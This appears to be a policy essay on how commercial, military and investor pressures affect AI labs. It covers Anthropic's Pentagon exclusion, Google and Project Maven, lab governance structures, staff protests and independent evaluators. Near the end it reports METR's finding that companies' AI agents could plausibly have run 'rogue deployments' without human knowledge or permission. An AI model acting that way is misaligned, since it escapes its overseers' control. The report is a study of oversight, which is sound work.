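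Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, which suggests that its stand improved its reputation among people it might hire. Some government interest also continued. In April, Amodei discussed Mythos, a new Anthropic model, with White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

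Nobody can say whether these gains outweighed the losses, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned if it had agreed. Its growth does show that it could afford to refuse. The company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its total for 2025, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction had prevented much of the expected harm. New models and rising demand for AI also explain some of the growth.

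### Whether a supplier may set such limits

A company may offer its product on certain terms, and the client may decline them. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree over what else the client may do to a company whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic never asked the courts to rule that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's restrictions, and neither court ruled that it must.

The Pentagon's best case starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect a large language model, so a client has to rely partly on tests and partly on trust in the company that trained it. Anthropic openly trains its models to refuse some requests. An official who expects a military need to conflict with those refusals could want the model removed without suspecting sabotage. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or place conditions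 on critical technology creates an operational risk whatever the supplier intends.

Katsas shared this concern, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. After the April decision, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that the military needed "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

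There is also a practical reason for a formal exclusion, since ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. The Pentagon told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers were too weak to deal with this. She replied that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum and that existing rules already restrict the use of barred companies as subcontractors.

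Anthropic's strongest argument is that a manufacturer often knows better than its client when a product will fail. The limits on Claude had also been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning, so commanders could plan around them. Hegseth himself said that other suppliers were available, so Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a military operation but could not stop the operation. The company also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sabotage the military.

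This argument supports the weapons ban better than the surveillance ban. For surveillance, Anthropic has to rely mostly on the more ordinary principle that a business may decline to take part in something it considers wrong. That principle justifies refusing to sell, but it gives Anthropic no authority over what the government does with another company's model.

Both sides worried about reliability. Katsas feared that a model would refuse to act when it was needed, and Anthropic feared that it would take actions it shouldn't. These are good reasons to test a model thoroughly for each military task, keep people able to take over from it, and avoid making an operation depend on a model whose behaviour nobody can predict. The majority's fear supports removing Claude from systems where a refusal could be fatal, but it gives little support to keeping Claude out of a contractor's routine paperwork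 for the Pentagon.

Former senior national security officials, former service secretaries and former defense secretary Leon Panetta filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute says its brief was the only one supporting the government.

### What other suppliers can now negotiate

The D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages safeguards because it treats the restrictions a company trains into its model as evidence of supply chain risk. A lab that builds in fewer refusals gives the Pentagon less to object to. A lab could put its limits only in the contract, where the client could more easily see and plan around them, but it would have no way to enforce them if the client violated the contract.

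The same argument could apply to OpenAI's arrangement. The company claims full discretion over the filters around its models, which gives it more direct control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. On the majority's reading, changing those filters could count as manipulating the product. Hegseth would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, and he has shown no sign of wanting to do so. But OpenAI's technical limits now depend more on the Pentagon's goodwill.

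The majority's definition of a risk could also cover ordinary software companies. National Law Review gives the examples of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying and a developer that can send out updates. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Anthropic argued more broadly in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

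Even an unlikely penalty can change a negotiation. Suppose a lab would lose a $200 million contract by refusing a term, and believes that refusing also carries a 10% chance of a further $2 billion loss. The expected cost of refusing is then $400 million, twice the value of the contract. At a 50% chance, it rises to $1.2 billion. Managers might reasonably accept a clause they would have resisted if they had only the contract to lose.

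After Lin's ruling, the next supplier to refuse a term has much less reason to fear a ban on all business with defence contractors, since the government has admitted that it had no legal basis for one. Exclusion from Pentagon work is the more realistic danger. A lab with mostly commercial customers can survive that, but a company that sells mainly to the military probably cannot, so the ruling helps military suppliers less.

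The rulings also affect whether a company should refuse publicly. Anthropic's public statements appear to have made its punishment worse, but they also gave it the free-speech claim it won in California. A company that refused quietly might provoke less anger, but it would find retaliation much harder to prove if the Pentagon excluded it anyway.

A supplier's best protection may be a product the client cannot easily replace. Michael was still trying to reach a deal the morning after the designation, and officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic six weeks later. The Pentagon is working to reduce such dependence by requiring interchangeable components and signing up more suppliers. If several leading labs had insisted on the same two bans in February, excluding all of them would have left the military without the best models. But OpenAI made its own agreement, so the Pentagon could punish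 Anthropic and still use a leading lab's models.

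## Leaving a contract, and who takes the work

A lab can stop working for a client by letting a contract run out or by declining to bid for the next one, or the client can remove it. Anthropic refused a term in February 2026 but wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon, and Hegseth decided that it should leave. A company has clearly put something ahead of the money if it gives up work it could have kept. If the client removes it, it may simply have misjudged the client. Whoever makes the decision usually also sets the timetable, which affects how easily the client can find a replacement.

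### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google let one Pentagon contract lapse and dropped out of the competition for another. The contract that lapsed was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had set up in April 2017 to speed up its use of AI. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in drone footage, so analysts would not have to watch all of it. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. The forecast in leaked internal emails was up to $250 million a year if the work grew.

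More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Project Maven and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses only. About a dozen people resigned. The dispute was about the purpose of the work and did not involve a score or target.

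On 1 June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not seek a new Maven contract when the current one expired in March 2019. Google therefore kept working on the project for about nine more months, and the Pentagon had that long to find another contractor.

In October 2018, Google also withdrew from the contest for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications make it hard to judge how much the principles mattered, because a company gives up little by leaving a contest it would probably lose. The Pentagon chose Microsoft, then cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight. In December 2022, about four years after Google withdrew, the Pentagon gave it a share of the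 replacement contract. Google also dropped its pledge not to build weapons less than seven years after making it.

Palantir, which builds data software for armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of Maven. By 2025 the ceiling on its contract was nearly $1.3 billion, more than 140 times the figure Greene had given. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*), the Maven Smart System is now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to search satellite images and drone footage, and have fed the results into language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

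The letter's signers had feared something like this, and Google's departure did not prevent it. One of the language models used in Maven was Claude, supplied by Anthropic, which had described safety as its purpose.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks when Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to phase it out within six months. According to a source close to Palantir in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, installing another model would be simple, but staff would also have to rebuild the tools around it and learn how the new model fails. Stanley expected to need more than a month just to begin, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*.

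An internal Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's AI technology. It allowed exemptions only for critical operations with no viable alternative. CBS News published the memo in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

On 14 June, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out "forever". The next day, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*), so up to a third may still have depended on Claude. By 10 September, about 90% of classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).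 Both figures come from the Pentagon, and they aren't directly comparable because the June figure covers AI workflows and the September figure covers classified work.

The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several said the military used it through Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless they were recalling earlier months. By either account, the Pentagon missed its deadline by several weeks.

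By the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's condition of "lawful" use under their existing contracts, and the Pentagon had just cleared xAI for classified work, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Michael told Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk that OpenAI's models were running within weeks of its classified deal.

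By May, eight developers had signed agreements. Michael called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute and promised that the military would never again rely on one model (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). Rand Waldron, an executive at the cloud supplier Oracle, thought officials wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers".

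Officials stayed interested in Anthropic's best models. In March, some government leaders privately wanted them for warfighting and cyber defence, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By May, the government had drafted policies that would let agencies use Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. A source told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute.

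The administration was also divided. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Later that month or in the first days of October, Trump met Dario Amodei twice at the White House and called him "great".

None of this changed the Pentagon's formal position. On 20 November, Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied that it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer is narrower than October's statement and would not rule out a use such as searching for software flaws.

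### Whether leaving changes the outcome

If a less careful supplier takes over at once, leaving keeps the lab from taking part in any harm but doesn't protect the people the work might hurt. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a version of this problem in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Someone who looked only at consequences would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this ignores George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as just another preference to weigh.

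A safety-focused lab cannot rely on integrity as heavily as George can. OpenAI and Anthropic justify their existence by the effect they hope to have on the world, so they need some reason to think that leaving a contract would improve that effect.

A lab would have a reason to keep a contract if, for example, its work for the client did 10 units of harm a year and a less careful replacement would do 12.

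| What happens | Harm over three years |
|---|---|
| The lab stays | 30 |
| The lab leaves and the replacement starts at once | 36 |
| The lab leaves and the work stops for six months before the replacement starts | 30 |
| The lab leaves, and publicity makes the replacement careful enough to do 9 units a year | 27 |

When a lab leaves a contract, a six-month pause in the work helps only once, but a careless replacement contractor does extra harm every year. After three years, that harm has cancelled the benefit of the pause. A lasting improvement in how the replacement behaves is worth more than the pause, even if the work never stops.

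Neither Google's exit nor Anthropic's appears to have interrupted the work. Google stayed until its contract ended, and the military kept using Claude during a war while it prepared other models. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported that Amodei had promised to help with a smooth transition. A sudden withdrawal could have put soldiers in danger, but a lab that leaves in an orderly way gives up most of the delay its exit might have caused.

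The evidence on quality is mixed. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had an incentive to present the change as a success. Another official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home produced as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is poor evidence about the models.

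A worse replacement would not necessarily do less harm. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. She told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of this bias early in the transition. Staff who have learned to look for Claude's mistakes may overlook the different ones a new model makes. A lab that leaves because its model is not reliable enough for lethal decisions should therefore worry about what its client will use instead.

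Publicity is the best answer to the argument that another company will take the work anyway. Scientific American attributed OpenAI's surveillance amendment to the backlash against Sam Altman from the public and his own staff. Anthropic's removal thus seems to have made OpenAI, its replacement, more careful about surveillance, one of the two uses at issue, though not as strict as Anthropic had wanted. The protest at Google also led to AI principles that restricted the company for several years.

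The client can also respond to publicity. Michael presented the eight agreements of May as a show of support from an industry that once avoided military work. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon will probably be less affected by the next departure.

Another weakness of the substitution argument is that every supplier can use it. If three labs would each rather refuse some work, but each accepts because another would otherwise do it, the client gets the work done even though all three wanted to refuse. Altman said on the morning of 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI made its deal the same day. If OpenAI had also refused, the Pentagon could still have turned to xAI, although sources told Axios that Grok might not be a like-for-like substitute. The argument is strongest when at least one capable supplier has no objection to the work, as Palantir had no objection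 to Maven.

In both cases, leaving did little to stop the work but somewhat more to change the terms on which others did it. That effect depended on people hearing about the disagreement. A lab that lets a contract lapse without explaining why can expect to have very little influence, and the same is true of the contractors who quietly dropped out of Indiana's employment programme over payment terms.

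### Avoiding the contracts from the start

A lab can avoid having to leave a contract by not taking customers. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. SSI planned to work without product cycles or short-term commercial pressure. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) quotes its website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI would release nothing before then, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026).

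Investors have funded this. SSI raised $1 billion within four months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia added $5 billion in July 2026. That makes $8 billion in all, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. SSI is an extreme case of a wider trend. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research labs that together raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35% of those labs had released anything commercial.

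Two years after its founding, SSI had no revenue, no product and no published research, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It has therefore kept its promise to stay out of the market. Outsiders can't judge whether it has kept its promise to put safety first, because it has shown almost nothing of its work. A lab with customers at least has to publish usage policies and let people test its models.

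SSI has also exchanged one kind of dependence for another. Before the deal with Nvidia, it relied mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia, which gained rare access to SSI's secret research, will now provide roughly ten times as much computing power. No published term gives Nvidia or any other investor control over what SSI builds or when. But SSI has no sales, so it has to persuade investors again each time it needs money, and Globes reported in August that they were pressing for a product.

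Sutskever's backers were by then expecting SSI to release a model. One investor had said that SSI would release its first model in August, and Globes described the release as days away. In October, Singh discussed SSI's funding and its goal but mentioned no model. If SSI sells a model that falls short of superintelligence, it will have departed from its plan, though a release meant to let outsiders test the research would fit its mission better than one meant to satisfy investors.

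The plan is also hard to sustain at the scale of the largest labs. SSI's $8 billion would last less than four months at the rate Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Sutskever is betting that better ideas can make up much of the difference, since he thinks just enlarging today's models brings diminishing returns. If he is wrong, SSI will need far more capital, as OpenAI did when it turned to Microsoft in 2019.

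## Whether staff, boards and trusts hold a lab to its purpose

A lab needs people who can object when a contract conflicts with its purpose. At Anthropic and OpenAI, these could be directors, trustees or employees. Directors and trustees have legal powers, while employees are mostly limited to complaining, refusing work or quitting. Any of them might have to respond to a use condition like the Pentagon's, or to the more general pressure for revenue that comes with investors' money.

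### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't set the weight of each, so a board could put profit first almost every time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that directors could give profit a weight of only 20%, and that no Delaware court has offered guidance on the balance.

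Directors satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and make a decision that at least one person of sound judgment would approve. A board could therefore turn down a military contract because of its purpose, or sign it because the revenue would pay for safety research, and either decision would probably survive in court.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, even though the purpose is supposed to benefit the public. Under Delaware law, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a suit far easier to bring, because 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion at the price set for its November share sale. An investor could sue because they think Anthropic gives up too much profit or because they think it neglects safety, and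 the same lenient test would apply in either case.

This legal form permits a board to put purpose first but rarely requires it. The permission lowers the risk that investors will sue over a contract the company refused. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its legal form, particularly if disputes like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it. The duty to balance these interests is not publicly known to have changed, delayed or stopped a contract at either company.

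### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. In 2023 Anthropic therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. It began with one seat out of five, gained more as Anthropic raised money, and now elects four of seven. The directors oversee the company and its chief executive, so the trustees can influence a decision only by choosing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves.

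Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. By January 2026 there were three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

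The trust's choice of directors also matters. According to Fried and Reiter, the four directors it had elected as of April 2026 were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, the software executive Jay Kreps, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These four gave the trust a nominal majority of the board, but one of them was a founder who helps run the company. If the Amodeis had wanted a contract and the three outsiders had opposed it, the outsiders would have needed the vote of a director elected by shareholders.

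### Who can outvote whom

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
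| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Class F stock is a single share. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, so Dario Amodei does not control it alone. Its voting weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new shares, so the founders keep 50.1% of the vote however much stock the company sells. They own only about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

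This arrangement can outlast most of the founders. According to the news site Libnanews's description of the final prospectus, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the share loses its power after a further 450 days, or about 18 months in all. The Los Angeles Times, covering the October version, had put the delay at about three years. Once the share loses its power, Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would slow a hostile takeover.

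Anthropic has warned investors that its choices "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and could make the shares worth less, according to a September copy of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reported a similar warning in the registration statement that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to complain later about a refused contract, but they do not commit Anthropic to refusing one.

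Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise over time. The trust's legal advisers described this as "a kind of failsafe", according to Fried and Reiter, who call it a kill switch. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not published the exact majority required. They expected investors to use this power only against trustees who were behaving unreasonably, because overruling them in a real emergency would bring public criticism.

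Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' Class E stock presumably exists partly for such votes. If that reading is right, the listing has protected the trust from outside investors but exposed it to insiders. That helps if the danger is a shareholder who wants faster growth, but is less reassuring if the founders themselves want a contract that the trustees think is wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the murkier aspects of the structure is what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders.

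The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they have less to gain personally than their stake implies. They may still want the company to grow because they believe its influence makes AI safer.

The trust may not see a difficult contract in time to act on it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions. Fried and Reiter put the notice at five days and found that it covered certain major transactions but carried no veto. A change to the permitted uses in a customer's contract would not obviously require notice. Even if it did, Pete Hegseth's ultimatum in February gave Anthropic only three days to answer, less than the notice period.

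No public evidence shows that the trust has changed, delayed or stopped a contract. The trustees may have advised Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's term, but the documented decision was Amodei's. Anthropic also had to consult the trust before rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, but the new version still dropped the promise to pause.

Customers may prefer a trust that rarely intervenes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was good for business, but clients could also infer from it that the people guarding Anthropic's mission were unlikely to disrupt their service.

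### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

OpenAI's non-profit controls the business, but a plan announced in December 2024 would have made it a large shareholder without a controlling vote. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have authority over the non-profit. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation and removed its cap on investors' profits, while the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

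The Foundation appoints every director of the business. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if two thirds of their votes support it, but the Foundation can fill the vacancies. It can also veto changes to the company's stated purpose and certain major transactions.

OpenAI's rules on safety and security are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission on these issues and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

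It is less clear whether these powers cover a customer's contract. Putting a model on a classified network is a form of deployment, so the committee could reasonably claim a say in it. But a model can work as its makers intended and still help a government watch its citizens. Someone would have to decide whether that is a safety issue or a civil liberties issue, and the ban on considering profit applies only to safety issues.

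The people who would use these powers also help run the business. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Jesse Fried's view that Altman had selected the current board and that it was unlikely to do "anything crazy" soon. The Foundation started with a 26% stake in the company, so its directors have more money to give to good causes when profits rise.

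Fried was less worried than Alnoor Ebrahim about the missing word "safely" in OpenAI's mission. He thought the attorneys general's conditions and the veto mattered more. This is a fair point about the Foundation's legal powers, but directors must be willing to use them, and a vaguer mission makes it easier to justify doing nothing.

The Foundation and its committee are not publicly known to have changed, delayed or stopped a contract. The two attorneys general have done more to hold OpenAI to its purpose. SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on OpenAI adopting a new legal form without a profit cap. OpenAI did so, but the attorneys general intervened to keep the business under the non-profit's control. They could do this because they work for the public, not OpenAI, though they changed the company's structure rather than a customer's contract.

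### A board that did try to stop a contract

Ben & Jerry's is the clearest example of mission guardians acting on a contract. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, but could not easily remove them.

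Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold its securities. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream. It later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which imposed term limits that removed three of the independent directors. The others resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, and the former directors are contesting the changes in court.

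Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can intervene too much as well as too little, harming investors and defeating their own purpose. They cite OpenAI's 2023 board as an example. The board dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety, but he returned within days, most of the directors who had removed him left, and prominent safety-minded researchers later quit to start rival companies.

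The argument rests on only two failures, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The paper also concedes that OpenAI's directors may have had motives other than safety. Still, both cases show that a legal power to stop something does little if the owner can work around it or the staff will not accept it. A kill switch makes a rash decision less likely, but it also gives trustees a reason to back down over a contract that investors or staff want.

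### Staff who organise

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023. About 700 of its 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. The letter shows that a threat to leave works when nearly everybody makes it at once and another employer is ready to hire them. No trust or foundation has used comparable power over an AI lab. TIME noted that these employees held valuable equity, so the letter does not show what they would have done if safety and their own wealth had favored the same choice.

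Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI opposed the Pentagon's terms by signing *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter that appeared in late February 2026. It asked their leaders to refuse the use of their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI still signed its Pentagon deal on 27 February. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March and said the company should have deliberated more about surveillance and lethal autonomy.

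Objections from OpenAI's staff probably helped to change the contract. The surveillance amendment of 2 March followed a backlash from both employees and the public, and nobody outside the company can separate the two influences. This is still the best-documented case of employees contributing to a change in an AI lab's contract since Google's staff protested against Project Maven in 2018.

Google's employees had less success in 2026. In April, hundreds of them asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly agreed to it on weaker terms than OpenAI's. Several rivals had accepted similar work by then. Google had also dropped its promise not to build weapons, so the protesters had no public rule to hold it to. The internal ethics review that preceded Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm competition may have achieved more than the protest.

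### Staff who leave

The best-known departures of autumn 2026 were about safety in general rather than a particular contract. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

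In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave as well. A supporter could argue that a lab needs skilled staff more than it needs any one customer, and that safety researchers lend a company their reputation even when they disagree with it. On this view, if enough of them left, the lab would lose both their skills and the credibility they give it.

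The usual argument against leaving is that it removes the people most likely to object. Albert Hirschman argued that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that those who remain resist less. OpenAI after 2023 seems to fit his description. A researcher who stays can also speak in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% while working there, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

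Whether resigning helps depends partly on how many people leave together. When one researcher resigns, the lab can hire someone with fewer doubts, and one fewer person is left to sign the next protest letter. If an entire safety team resigned on the same day over a specific contract, the lab would have to delay the work or explain to the public why it was going ahead without them. Bengio's advice would probably achieve more if staff made a joint demand with a deadline than if each person decided separately.

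No contract is publicly known to have changed because Coxon or Robinson left. Their warnings may have affected what the companies did afterwards, but neither company has said so.

### Shares and silence

Employees who own part of a lab lose money if they damage it. According to Fried and Reiter's summary, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes staff paid in equity as "superstakeholders" because they will tend to care more about profit than the social mission.

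Anthropic's listing made this concern more pressing because it was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders must keep at least some of their shares for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027.

An employee with $5 million in shares who sold the full 10% would still hold $4.5 million. If a public warning about a contract lowered the share price by 10%, that employee would lose $450,000, at least on paper, and so would many colleagues. Quitting quietly would not affect the price, but the employee would normally give up any shares not yet earned.

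Wealth can also make some employees feel free to object or resign, because those with several million dollars no longer need the salary once they can sell their shares. Staff are probably least likely to speak up before then. That period covers the months after Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models, when staff may have to argue against resuming too soon.

### Which check works better

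Staff have so far had a stronger record on contracts than boards or trusts, mainly because they can act quickly. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within three days of announcing it. Employees also know the product, and some hear about a deal while the lab is still negotiating it. Replacing experienced researchers is slow and expensive, so managers have a reason to listen even without a legal duty to.

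But employees have no duty to protect the mission, and the same power can work against it, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Secrecy also weakens employees' influence. Few know the terms of a classified contract, and those with security clearances cannot discuss everything they see.

Directors and trustees, by contrast, keep their powers after public anger has faded, and OpenAI's directors have written instructions to ignore profit on safety matters. But a board does not normally read every customer's contract, and Anthropic's trustees can respond to a bad contract only by replacing directors, which is a drastic step to take over a disputed clause.

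A lab could partly offset this by telling its trustees about certain contracts earlier. Anthropic already has an officer who checks major contracts against its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that policy covers catastrophic risks, not clauses on buying Americans' location data. The officer could also check contracts against the company's published limits on use and send any exception to the trustees before the company signs. Employees who spotted a problem would then have an alternative to going to the press.

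## Safety evaluators that depend on the labs they test

Outside evaluators don't work for the lab they examine, but they face a smaller version of its conflict. An evaluator's job is to find dangers in AI models and report them publicly. The lab decides whether to let the evaluator in, and it would usually prefer a quick, narrow and favourable report. The evaluator's main reward is access, and labs don't have to disclose the criteria they use to choose evaluators. No published agreement ties an evaluator's pay or renewal to a score.

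METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has been unusually frank about how depending on the labs affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its private information, and METR was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explained that it needs good working relationships with the companies.

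METR stood by its conclusion that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to stop.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR says on its website that it relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts made by or at the direction of people who work at frontier labs. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

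This policy is expensive. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must compete with the labs for staff. The policy also rules out gifts from Anthropic's newly wealthy employees.

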